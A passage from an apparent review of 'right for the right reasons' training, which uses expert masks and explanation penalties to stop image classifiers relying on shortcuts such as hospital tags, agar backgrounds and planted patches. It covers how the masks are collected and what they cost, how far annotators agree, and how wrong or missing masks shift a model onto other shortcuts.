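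Any guarantee from Cert-R4 would cover only the neighbourhoods of the training examples and the regions that someone has marked. A later section covers how R4 performs when masks are missing or wrong.

### Why the same method gets different scores in different papers

Models trained with the gradient penalty have had average test accuracies from 72.5% to 99.0% on datasets called Decoy MNIST. The table compares results from Ross and colleagues (2017), Friedrich and colleagues (2022), *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) and Ghitu and colleagues (2025).

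| Year | Shortcut | Network | Standard training | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Grey square in a random corner | Fully connected, two hidden layers | 55 | about 96 |
| 2022 | Grey square in a random corner | Small convolutional network | 78.9 | 98.8 |
| 2023 | Coloured decoy filling half the image | Fully connected, three hidden layers | 15.1 | 72.5 |
| 2025 | Small grey patch in a random corner | Fully connected, one hidden layer | 63.9 | 92.2 |

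The decoy explains most of the low scores in 2023. The researchers enlarged it because all the methods did equally well on the original squares. The original square covers 2% of the image, while their decoy covers half, and every pixel in it reveals the digit. The linear calculation predicts that random noise and the gradient penalty will do badly under these conditions. The researchers also swapped the decoy and the digit between the two sides at random. CDEP scored 14.5% on this version, after scoring about 97% on the corner squares in two earlier studies.

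The network matters too. Interval bounds with the gradient penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.0% on the half-image decoy in 2023, but 88.1% on the easier corner patches in 2025, although Wicker and Piratla worked on both papers. The 2023 network had three hidden layers, while the 2025 network had one. The seven-point difference in accuracy is about as large as Cert-R4's lead over the same method in the 2025 paper.

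Scores on ISIC differ for similar reasons. Interval bounds had a worst-group accuracy of 64.2% in the 2023 paper and 69.6% in the 2025 paper. The two papers trained different small networks from scratch. The CDEP experiments used a large pretrained network and reported AUC and F1, so their figures can't be compared with either paper's.

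## How are marks collected, and how reliable are the people who make them?

The methods described so far start from a finished mask. Researchers who plant a shortcut know where it is, but in a hospital or laboratory someone has to decide which parts of each image are irrelevant. That person can mark these parts before training or correct a trained model's attributions.

### Marking in advance or correcting afterwards

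An expert who marks images in advance has to guess what a model might use. A radiologist may mark the metal token in every X-ray but overlook other clues to which hospital took the image. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, raise this objection to methods that start with a list of possible shortcuts, because a model may use one that nobody listed. Marking in advance can also waste time on regions the model would never have used. Its advantage is that the marks don't depend on whether an attribution method works.

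When experts correct a trained model, they spend their time on the regions the model seems to use. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, add that experts don't have to know the right reasons beforehand, as long as they can recognise a wrong one when they see it. Schramowski and colleagues assume that the attribution is faithful to the model, and the method works only if it is. One Grad-CAM heatmap from Friedrich and colleagues missed the grey square, and an expert who saw only that heatmap would have found nothing to correct.

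A correction also covers only the shortcuts that the current model uses. For example, the dark corners of the skin images showed up in heatmaps only after Friedrich and colleagues had penalised the coloured patches. Correcting a model afterwards can therefore take several rounds.

### One round of explanatory interactive learning

Explanatory interactive learning is a loop in which a person sees a model's predictions and attributions, corrects them, and retrains the model on the corrections. Take the bad model from the first section, with a weight of 4 on the hospital tag and 1 on the lung. One round might go as follows:

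1. The program selects an X-ray from a pool of images.
2. It shows the radiologist the prediction (a 92% probability of pneumonia) and the attribution (4 for the tag and 1 for the lung).
3. The radiologist confirms that the patient has pneumonia, but marks the tag as irrelevant.
4. The program adds the image, the label and the mask to the training data and retrains the model with an explanation penalty or with altered copies of the image.

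The loop continues until the expert is satisfied or runs out of time. If the prediction and the attribution are both right, the expert does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, Schramowski and colleagues ask only for the correct label. The loop exists mainly for the remaining case, in which the model gives the right answer for a wrong reason, so there is no wrong label to correct.

The way the program selects images affects what the expert can find. In active learning, an older technique for saving annotators' time, programs often select the examples the model is least certain about, which can hide a shortcut. The bad model gives a sick patient with a tag a 92% probability of pneumonia, and a sick patient without one 18%. Because 18% is closer to 50%, a program that selects by uncertainty would show the radiologist the untagged patient first. She would correct the label, which is useful,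 but she wouldn't see the tag highlighted. Friedrich and colleagues selected images at random for all six methods they compared.

### Sugar beet leaves on agar

Schramowski and colleagues applied this approach to a shortcut that they had not added to the data themselves. They cut discs two centimetres wide from sugar beet leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. A hyperspectral camera recorded each disc in many narrow bands of light, from violet to the near infrared. The dataset has 2,410 images, 504 of healthy discs and 1,906 of discs infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot.

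They trained one network on the hyperspectral images and another on ordinary three-colour images made from the same recordings. The hyperspectral network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on healthy and infected discs) of 99%, where guessing gives 50%. This seemed too high, because only about half of the infected discs had visible symptoms.

The researchers computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for each test image and used a program to group similar heatmaps. The hyperspectral network's heatmaps followed one pattern for each class. For discs it classified as healthy, the heatmaps covered large areas of the leaf. For infected discs, they highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements showed that the agar around infected discs reflected light differently. Even if the infection caused that difference, it would not help in a field, where leaves don't lie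 on agar.

A plant biologist examined the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. A program could turn this rule into a mask for each image, with 0 on the leaf and 1 everywhere else, so nobody had to correct the images one by one. The researchers therefore describe the interaction as simulated. They retrained both networks from the same initial parameters with the Grad-CAM penalty and chose its strength by looking at the resulting heatmaps.

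The researchers had no test images without the shortcut, so they made some by replacing the background with a uniform value. They used the average of the background in the training images for one version and the average of the whole images for the other. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Test images | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original | 99 | 95 |
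| Hyperspectral, average background | 81 | 87 |
| Hyperspectral, average of whole images | 50 | 82 |
| Three-colour, original | 89 | 87 |

After retraining, the hyperspectral network's heatmaps stayed on the leaf and often picked out individual spots. The network still classified discs without visible symptoms. It lost four points on the original images, as expected once the agar no longer helped, but did better than the standard network with either replacement.

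The correction is less complete than the heatmaps suggest. Replacing the background doesn't change the leaf, so a network that ignored the background would still have scored 95%. The corrected network's score fell to 87% and 82%, so it still responded to the background. It may have done so because the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, but an expert who marks the background as irrelevant wants the network to ignore it entirely.

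The three-colour network never fully stopped using the background. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but none gave acceptable heatmaps in all five runs. They suggest that the hyperspectral network could switch to signs of disease outside the visible colours, which the three-colour network did not receive. An expert can therefore correctly mark what to ignore and the model can still be poor, if the rest of the input contains too little information.

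Another experiment in the paper used everyday photographs of animals and buses. Some of the horse pictures had a text tag naming their source. When the researchers marked the tag's location, the tag disappeared from the heatmaps, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test pictures have the same tags, so this drop can't show whether the model got better or worse at recognising horses.

### What a mark costs

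One rule from the biologist produced 2,410 masks. Marks made this way take the least effort, but a program must be able to find the region, as it can when a green leaf lies on pale jelly. The masks for coloured patches in the skin images came from a similar rule about colour. A mistake in such a rule can affect every image.

Without a rule, a person has to mark each image individually. Outlining a region pixel by pixel gives the most exact mask, while drawing a box around it is faster but includes some of the surroundings. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) gives some timings for boxes. Crowd workers saw 90 photographs with boxes that a face detector had supposedly drawn. About half of them corrected the boxes, deleting wrong ones and drawing new ones around missed faces, and the others only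 judged whether the boxes were right. The whole study took about 14 minutes on average, including instructions and questionnaires, or at most about nine seconds per image. But only 18 of the 90 images contained errors, so most of that time went on checking boxes rather than drawing them.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, gave participants six seconds to confirm a box or move it without resizing it. They paid £1 for a session of 40 images, or 2.5 pence per image. Checking the 21,654 skin images used to test CDEP would take 36 hours at six seconds each. A dermatologist's time costs far more than a crowd worker's, and deciding whether a region matters for a diagnosis may well take longer than finding a face.

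People can mark words in a text with a click, but Schramowski and colleagues found right and wrong reasons harder to define for language than for images. Friedrich and colleagues also mention feedback given as a general statement, such as never to use the shape of a certain object. This is quick to state, but somebody has to translate it into a quantity that training can penalise.

### Masks for a million photographs

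ImageNet contains more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi asked people to judge what individual units in a network respond to, rather than outline regions in so many images. They used a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. In such networks, the units in the last layer before the output often respond to patterns that people can recognise, such as wires or tree branches.

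The network has 2,048 of these units. For each class, Singla and Feizi calculated

importance = average activation of the unit × weight from the unit to the class

where the average covers the training images that the network assigned to the class. They kept the five units with the highest importance. For each unit, crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps showing where it responded, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. They also saw a description of the class and three typical photographs.

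Five workers then said whether the highlighted pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as "spurious", which the paper defines as likely to appear with the object without being part of it; otherwise it counted as core. In 232 classes, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 units spurious.

For each unit, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images in the class with the highest activation and used the unit's heatmaps as masks, with values between 0 and 1. This gave masks for 52,521 images. They checked the masks by asking workers to compare the heatmaps of the five images with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers agreed that both sets showed the same thing.

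*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images. Workers gave roughly 50,000 answers, half to classify the units and half to check the masks. That is about one answer for every 25 images, although workers had to look at several images for each answer.

This time the check covered the 260 images that activated each unit most. A unit passed if most workers confirmed that its heatmaps kept showing the same pattern, and 95.3% of units did. The rate was 96.5% for core units but 86.8% for spurious ones (83 of 630 failed), and an explanation penalty would use the spurious masks. Nobody checked the masks for images outside the top 260, and Singla and colleagues warn that these may be worse.

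The masks may also cover only part of the pattern. Singla and Feizi consider them good enough for testing a model by adding noise to the marked region. Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for a penalty, since the model can still use the part the mask leaves out.

When Singla and colleagues trained models on the larger dataset, they treated everything outside the core masks as irrelevant, because they had far more core masks than spurious ones. Pixels that nobody had judged therefore counted as irrelevant, whereas the masks of Ross and colleagues would leave them unpenalised. Adding noise to these regions and penalising gradients there raised accuracy by 12 points on images with noise outside the core. But this test is easy for the models because it uses the same kind of noise as their training.

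### Do people correct a model consistently?

Someone who corrects many attributions in a row may become more trusting or more suspicious of the model. Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the order in which people see a model's errors affects their corrections. They recruited 713 people online for two experiments and showed them heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box that supposedly showed what a face detector had relied on. There was no detector, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves.

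In the first experiment, 359 participants each checked 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second half for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed the same for a third. In the second experiment, 354 participants completed two sessions. The share of correct boxes in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that they were updating the model, and all groups saw the same second session.

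The table shows how much of the face's true box the participants' boxes covered on average, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (exact).

| Images | First experiment | Second experiment, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Difficult | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Model's box correct | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Model's box wrong | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections. Average overlap was 0.75 or 0.76 in every group of the first experiment and 0.78 in every group of the second. A few differences on correct or wrong boxes were statistically significant, but they were no larger than 0.03, and Pesenti and colleagues think they may be noise.

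The order in which participants saw errors had its clearest effect on how much they agreed with the model's wrong boxes on difficult images, and this effect appeared only in the first experiment. Among participants who saw most of the errors early, their own boxes overlapped the model's wrong boxes by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.24 in the other two groups. The early errors seem to have made them slightly more sceptical. In the second experiment, the quality of the first session had no such effect on the next one, perhaps because people reset their expectations when they heard about an update.

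The difficulty of the image mattered much more. The boxes had a fixed size, so an average overlap of 0.62 means that, on average, 38% of the correct region was outside the box and an equal area of other pixels was inside it. This average may combine exact placements with complete misses. People also made correct boxes worse. On difficult images in the first experiment, model boxes that started exactly on the face ended up with an average overlap of 0.67. Pesenti and colleagues call the feedback generally satisfactory, which is fair for the easy images. People would probably have done better on the difficult ones with sharper images and more than six seconds.

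Earlier work had suggested that the order in which people see a system succeed and fail was a bigger problem. According to Pesenti and colleagues, Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who first saw a system succeed relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who first saw it fail underestimated it. But participants in that study chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system's output, so its results are weaker evidence about explanatory interactive learning than those of Pesenti and colleagues, whose participants made corrections.

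### Correcting a model can lower trust in it

In a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants who corrected a system's boxes rated it as less accurate and trusted it less than those who only judged whether the boxes were right. This happened even when the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds. The researchers suggest that correcting an error takes effort and makes the error easier to remember.

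The effect may depend on how subjective the correction is. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) again found lower trust among people who corrected boxes, whether or not they believed that the system was learning from them. But correcting the system's choice of the words most relevant to a text's topic had no significant effect on trust. The researchers had expected this difference, because a box around a face is either right or wrong, whereas the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion. Marks of irrelevance can be of either kind. A metal token clearly isn't part of a lung, but doctors could disagree about whether a shadow next to it matters.

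Both studies measured trust, which isn't the same as the quality of the marks. An expert who trusts a model less might check it more carefully, or might stop using it.

Schramowski and colleagues tested whether people notice when a model gets the right answers for the wrong reason. They told 106 participants the correct rule for classifying black-and-white images of nine pixels, then showed them a simulated model whose accuracy rose to 100%. One group saw no explanations, another saw explanations that came to match the correct rule, and a third saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule. The third group trusted the model significantly less than either of the others, although all three groups saw the same predictions. So people can recognise a wrong reason, at least when they know the right one and the images are this small.

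### What these studies say about experts

Honeycutt and colleagues used faces because finding one requires no training, and Pesenti and colleagues did the same. The instructions also told participants where the box should be. These experiments therefore measure how well people find something they already know to be relevant, in some cases under time pressure. The results on order and trust may well carry over to doctors, who also get tired and remember errors. However, earlier work cited in the 2020 study suggests that experts are more likely than novices to check a system's output before relying on it.

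The studies can't show how well experts judge relevance. Researchers can score every correction to a face's position because they know where the face is, but when two radiologists mark a region of an X-ray differently, there is often no known answer to check them against.

### When experts disagree

The plant study relied on one biologist's decision, and the other studies in this section used crowd workers or lay volunteers. None of them shows how often two experts would mark the same region as irrelevant.

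Agreement is also easy to overstate. Suppose two radiologists each mark 5% of an X-ray as irrelevant, and half of each marked area overlaps with the other's. They agree on 95% of the pixels, but mostly because both left 92.5% of the image unmarked. Their marks together cover the other 7.5%, and they agree on only a third of that area. The one-third figure is more informative for a penalty that acts only on marked pixels.

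Developers then have to combine the marks. They can penalise every pixel that any expert marked, or only those that all experts marked. They can also use fractional mask values with the gradient penalty. If two of three experts mark a pixel, a value of 2/3 reduces the penalty there to 4/9 of its full value, because the formula squares the product of the mask and the gradient. Friedrich and colleagues suggest weighting each mark by how much the person knows and how certain they are.

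Singla and Feizi used a majority vote instead. If each of five workers had a 20% chance of error and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a misunderstanding that the workers share. The workers also rated their confidence, but these ratings did not affect the result.

Even careful markers can disagree about whether context counts as relevant. The bright flame of a burning match can make the matchstick unrecognisable. The flame is good evidence that there is a matchstick in the picture, but the workers' definition makes it spurious because it isn't part of the stick. Singla and colleagues use this example to argue that context can be useful. In their data, a unit that probably responds to mountains is spurious for alpine ibex, skis and marmots, but core for valleys and volcanoes. For 15 of the 1,000 classes, workers judged all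 five units spurious. A penalty on every marked region would act against all five patterns the network relies on most for those classes.

Whether experts should mark context as relevant depends on how people will use the model. The rulers in the skin images carry information because they reflect a doctor's suspicion of cancer. A dermatologist who wants a second opinion would mark them as irrelevant, since the network would otherwise repeat the first doctor's opinion. Someone searching an archive for photographs of likely cancers might want the network to use them. Two experts can therefore mark the same image differently without either making a mistake, so developers should tell them what the model is for before they start.

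Experts often find it easier to agree on what is irrelevant than on what is relevant. Schramowski and colleagues point out that even an expert can't be sure what a valid explanation would look like for a leaf in the early stages of infection, but the biologist could still tell that the agar was irrelevant.

### Shortcuts that experts cannot see

An expert can sometimes mark a shortcut without seeing it. The hyperspectral camera recorded infrared light, which people can't see. The heatmaps showed that the network relied on the agar, and the biologist could rule it out from the location alone, without seeing how the agar differed between the two classes.

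Identifying shortcuts from heatmaps fails when the shortcut lies in the same place as the core feature. For example, if one hospital's scanner gives the whole image a slightly different texture, a model can rely on that texture within the lung, and its heatmap will look correct. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss signals that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender or race, because neither heatmaps nor altered images would reveal them.

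Singla and Feizi also showed their workers only five of the 2,048 units for each class. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher in the ranking, and Singla and Feizi conclude that a thorough search may have to go further down the list. The units also belong to the network that produced the masks, so if another network relies on a pattern that none of them responds to, the workers never judge it.

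## How many examples must be marked, and what does a wrong mark cost?

Experts rarely have time to mark every training image, and some of their marks will be wrong. A few dozen marked images can be enough in favourable cases. The harm from a wrong mark depends mostly on whether it covers a core feature and whether the expert has overlooked another shortcut.

### Fifty marked images or a thousand

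Ross and colleagues marked the corners in only some of their coloured images to see how many marked images it takes to switch a network from the corner rule to the top-row rule. They needed about 1,000, or 5% of the dataset. When they put marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough, or about 0.2% of the dataset.

They don't explain the difference, but the batch size may explain it. Training adjusted the parameters after each batch of 256 images. If 50 of about 20,000 images are marked, a random batch contains 0.64 marked images on average, and about half of all batches contain none. The penalty is zero in those batches, so the parameters move towards the corner rule again. With 1,000 marked images, the average is about 13 per batch. Including 13 of the 50 marked images in every batch would apply about as much penalty as using random batches with 1,000 marked images.

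So few images can be enough because the network uses the same parameters for every image. The corners are always in the same place, so a penalty that stops the network from using them in 50 images should mostly stop it in the others too. This is harder in Decoy MNIST, where the grey square can be in any corner. If an expert marked only squares on the left, a fully connected network could keep using the squares on the right.

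### Marks instead of more labels

Ross and colleagues also tested whether marks reduce the number of labelled images a network needs. They gave every training image the same mask and varied the number of images. The network needed almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy without a mask, but fewer than 100 with a mask over everything except the corners. Masks over the top row, or over everything except the top row, also helped.

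A mask over the corners alone lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. The mask forced the network to learn the top-row rule, which may need more data because three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways, while the four corners can share a colour in only four ways. An expert who correctly rules out an easy shortcut may therefore need to supply more labelled examples for the model to learn the harder rule.

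In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) studied training sets of 10 to 1,500 images. Their marks highlight a small region that is enough to decide the label, such as the beak in photographs of two bird species that differ only in beak size. They argue that highlighting the right reason is easier than listing every wrong one.

The method alternates between two stages. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second passes a copy of the image that shows only the highlighted region through the convolutional layers, and trains an extra layer to make the full image's features more like the copy's. Only the extra layer changes in the second stage, which keeps the two objectives from cancelling each other out in the layers that extract features.

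The table gives average test accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50. In the last two rows, the training images had a square in the top left corner for foxes and in the top right corner for cats, and the test images had no squares.

| Task | Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles pointing up or down | 100 | 68.7 | 64.3 | 87.4 |
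| Two bird species | 60 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 86.0 |
| Drawings of foxes and cats | 50 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 75.0 |
| Drawings of foxes and cats | 1,000 | 83.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Foxes and cats with squares | 50 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| Foxes and cats with squares | 1,000 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |

Adding labelled images helped a lot when there was no shortcut. When the squares provided one, a model trained on labels alone stayed near 60% accuracy even with twenty times as many images. More labels can't replace expert marks when the shortcut predicts every label correctly.

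The gradient penalty helped little on the drawings, which is hard to reconcile with the hundredfold saving that Ross and colleagues found. The relevant pixels in Ross and colleagues' coloured images were always in the same position, which may explain part of the difference. Tao and Shokri conclude that existing methods do not work well in practice, but they tested only the gradient penalty.

They also tried marking only the rarer class, which in one test meant marking 5 of 50 triangles. They then tested the networks on pentagons that follow the same rule. Accuracy was 57.3% with labels alone, 61.8% with five images marked and 79.9% with all 50 marked. Marking five images therefore gave only a fifth of the improvement from marking all 50.

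Whether marks save money depends on the size of the dataset. Tao and Shokri price a label at 1.2 cents and a box at 3.6 cents. An image with both costs 4.8 cents, so marks save money only if they reduce the number of images needed more than fourfold. On the fox and cat drawings, 50 marked images ($2.40) gave about the same accuracy as 500 with labels only ($6.00), but 500 marked images ($24) did no better than 1,500 with labels only ($18). Tao and Shokri report that marks reduce the number of images needed by three to ten times and conclude that marks are cheaper, but this is not true when the reduction is less than fourfold.

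### When only some images have masks

Ghitu and colleagues claim that R4, which penalises the largest gradient near each example, can reduce reliance on shortcuts with masks on just 20% of the training images. In one experiment, they kept all the Decoy MNIST images and reduced the share that had masks. Worst-group accuracy dropped rapidly with the gradient penalty and with interval bounds. Two variants of R4, Rand-R4 and Adv-R4, did significantly better, and a third, Cert-R4, was unaffected until no masks were left. In another experiment, they reduced images and masks together, on both Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM. The gradient penalty again did poorly, while Cert-R4 lost less than 10% in accuracy.

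The first experiment's comparison is seriously flawed because Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay (the penalty on large parameters) proportionally as they removed masks. This couldn't affect Cert-R4, which uses no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, but the other methods depend on a well-tuned value. An appendix reports that when weight decay was kept fixed, worst-group accuracy hardly changed with the share of masks for any method that used it. The steep drop for the older methods may therefore come from weaker weight decay rather than missing masks.

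This makes the 20% figure less of an advantage for R4, since older methods may also need few masks on a dataset this easy. On Decoy DERM, which has larger patches and more complex images, most methods did slightly worse with fewer masks. Ghitu and colleagues also cite their results on ISIC, where fewer than half of the images have masks. But the images without masks are the ones without coloured patches, so they don't need masks.

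Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested small numbers of marks on ordinary photographs. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection in which one photograph can show several kinds of object, with boxes drawn around the objects. Their energy loss rewards the model for keeping its attribution inside the box:

energy loss = −(positive attribution inside the box) / (positive attribution in the whole image)

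With boxes on 25 images, or 1% of the training data, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, and F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked almost as well as boxes on all of them.

These figures measure the same attribution that training optimised, so they are weak evidence of what the model relies on. A more informative test uses Waterbirds-100, where the training images always show waterbirds against water and land birds against land, but the test images mix them. Boxes on 1% of the training images raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%, averaged over four runs, which is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

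On the ordinary photographs, Rao and colleagues usually found a trade-off between accuracy and keeping the attribution inside the boxes. The test photographs have the same helpful backgrounds as the training photographs, so a model that ignores the backgrounds loses useful evidence.

### What an error in the mask does to the loss

The nine-pixel X-ray from the first section shows how mask errors change what a model learns. Suppose there is a second shortcut, a heart-monitor wire, which turns the bottom-right pixel w white for every sick patient in the training data and for no healthy one. The model becomes

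log-odds = a·t + d·w + b·c − 2.5

where t is the tag and c is the lung, and any weights that add up to 5 fit the labels equally well. Suppose also that training puts a small penalty on every squared weight, and that marking a pixel makes its squared weight cost 100 times as much. The cheapest weights that add up to 5 are then inversely proportional to their costs. The last two columns of the table give the model's probability of pneumonia for sick patients at other hospitals.

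| Marked pixels | Weight on tag | Weight on wire | Weight on lung | No tag, no wire | Tag, no wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 30% | 70% |
| Tag | 0.02 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 50% | 50% |
| Tag and wire | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.90 | 92% | 92% |
| Tag and lung | 0.05 | 4.90 | 0.05 | 8% | 8% |

If the expert marks the tag but overlooks the wire, the mask is 0 at the wire, so the penalty there is zero. The weights must still add up to 5, so half of the weight the model loses on the tag goes to the wire and half to the lung.

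If the expert marks the lung by mistake as well as the tag, the penalty suppresses both equally. Almost all the weight moves to the wire, and the model misses the disease in patients without one, which is worse than if the expert had marked nothing. If there were no wire, the model would have nothing unmarked to use, so it would either lose some accuracy on the labels or keep using the marked pixels.

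Strengthening the penalty corrects neither mistake. It has almost no effect on the model's reliance on the wire that the expert failed to mark, and it makes the model rely even less on a lung wrongly marked as irrelevant.

### Masks with inaccurate edges

An imprecise mask can be too small, which leaves part of the shortcut unpenalised, or too large, which penalises part of the core feature. Suppose the tag and the lung each cover four identical pixels and there is no wire. Without marks, each gets a total weight of 2.5. A mask over three of the four tag pixels reduces the tag's total to 1.0. A mask over the whole tag and one lung pixel reduces it to 0.07, and the other three lung pixels compensate for the masked one. In this model, a mask slightly too large is better than one slightly too small.

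Ghitu and colleagues found the opposite in experiments on images. They trained R4 on Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM with masks that they had enlarged, shrunk, shifted slightly or moved far away from the patch. Enlarged masks lowered worst-group accuracy the most. Masks that were shifted or moved far away also lowered it, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. Shrunken masks had very little effect.

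The simple model is probably wrong here because its lung pixels are interchangeable. In a real image, different parts of a digit or a skin lesion carry different information, so the rest can't make up for the part under the mask. The model may still explain why shrunken masks do so little harm. In it, the tag's weight falls by more than half even when one of the tag's pixels stays unmarked, because a shortcut that covers fewer pixels needs a larger weight on each, which makes it harder to learn.

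When Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, the results with the energy loss barely changed. This is consistent with the findings on enlarged masks, because their boxes mark what is relevant. Enlarging such a box leaves more of the background unpenalised, just as shrinking a mask of irrelevant pixels does. Both studies suggest that penalising too little is safer than penalising too much, and that an annotator who is unsure where a tag ends should leave the doubtful pixels unmarked.

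This tolerance depends on the loss. Rao and colleagues also tested an L1 loss, which adds up the differences between the mask and the scaled attribution at each pixel. This loss pushes the model to spread its attribution evenly over the whole box, including any background inside it. Its results got much worse as the boxes grew. The energy loss lets the model concentrate its attribution in any part of the box.

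Ghitu and colleagues conclude that developers should care more about the quality of masks than about their number. The damage from enlarged masks supports this, but the team tested inaccurate masks only with R4 and only on planted patches. Their evidence that the number hardly matters comes mainly from Decoy MNIST, where all the patches look much the same.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

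Marking only the tag in the example above helps patients with neither a tag nor a wire by raising their probability from 30% to 50%. But it lowers the probability for sick patients with a tag and no wire from 70% to 50%, because they used to benefit from the tag and the model now relies more on the wire they lack.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. To study it, they built UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a model must tell urban cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

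Li and colleagues note that worst-group accuracy can hide the problem, because the worst group is usually the one where both shortcuts mislead. They therefore measure how far accuracy drops when only the background is unusual, when only the object is unusual, and when both are. Some of the methods they tested, including some designed to combat shortcuts, reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased it on the other.

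Just Train Twice trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. On UrbanCars, it closed the gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points (Alavi, 2026, *Peel, Don't Whack*).

Alavi also placed photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some, so that both the background and the watermark usually indicated the type of bird. To suppress a shortcut, Alavi replaced it at random in every training image, which is a form of perturbation training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

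| Shortcut suppressed | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background | 93.5 | – | 93.4 |
| Watermark | – | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

Suppressing one shortcut lowered accuracy by four to six points where the other shortcut misled the model, although the worst group improved every time. In another experiment, Alavi planted eight shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs and suppressed four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four misled the model. Alavi used AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so these results need independent confirmation.

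A drop like this can happen even if the model relies no more than before on the remaining shortcut. Suppose that the car contributes 3 units of evidence, the background 4 and the object 2. If only the background misleads, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. Without the object, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the model is wrong, although the background still contributes 4. If both shortcuts mislead, suppressing the object raises the total from −3 to −1. In Alavi's linear model, suppressing another shortcut therefore never lowers worst-group accuracy, and the expert doesn't have to find every shortcut as long as the core feature outweighs all the unmarked ones together.

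Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it arises mainly when people identify shortcuts and make the masks. That is fair, but finding all the important shortcuts is hard even in familiar data. Li and colleagues found that many training images of cartons in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points.

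An overlooked shortcut also makes wrong marks more harmful. In the X-ray example, suppose an expert wrongly marks the lung in 1% of the training images. If the tag and the wire are marked in every image, the probability for a sick patient with neither tag nor wire falls only from 92% to 91%. If the expert has overlooked the wire, the probability falls from 50% to 30%, which cancels all the benefit of marking the tag.

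Alavi found something similar when training on altered images. Wrong marks do a different kind of harm there, because changing a core feature while keeping the label produces a mislabelled example. Alavi simulated this by pasting a bird of the other class into 5% of the altered images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was suppressed. Training was more robust to these errors when both shortcuts were suppressed.

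The theory's explanation is that the bird must match the label more often than the watermark does to outweigh it. The watermark matches the label in 90% of the training images, so this would allow up to 10% of the edits to be wrong, but accuracy collapsed well before that point. Alavi then accounted for one class making up only 21% of the data and got a limit of 3%. This limit fits the results, but Alavi derived it after seeing them.

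## What if the irrelevant feature is not a region of the input?

An expert can't mark a shortcut correctly if every pixel that carries it also carries the core feature. Examples include the scanner texture mentioned earlier and a scanner that brightens the whole X-ray. Similarly, an object's colour covers the same pixels as its shape, and the sarcastic tone of a written review comes from the same words as its content.

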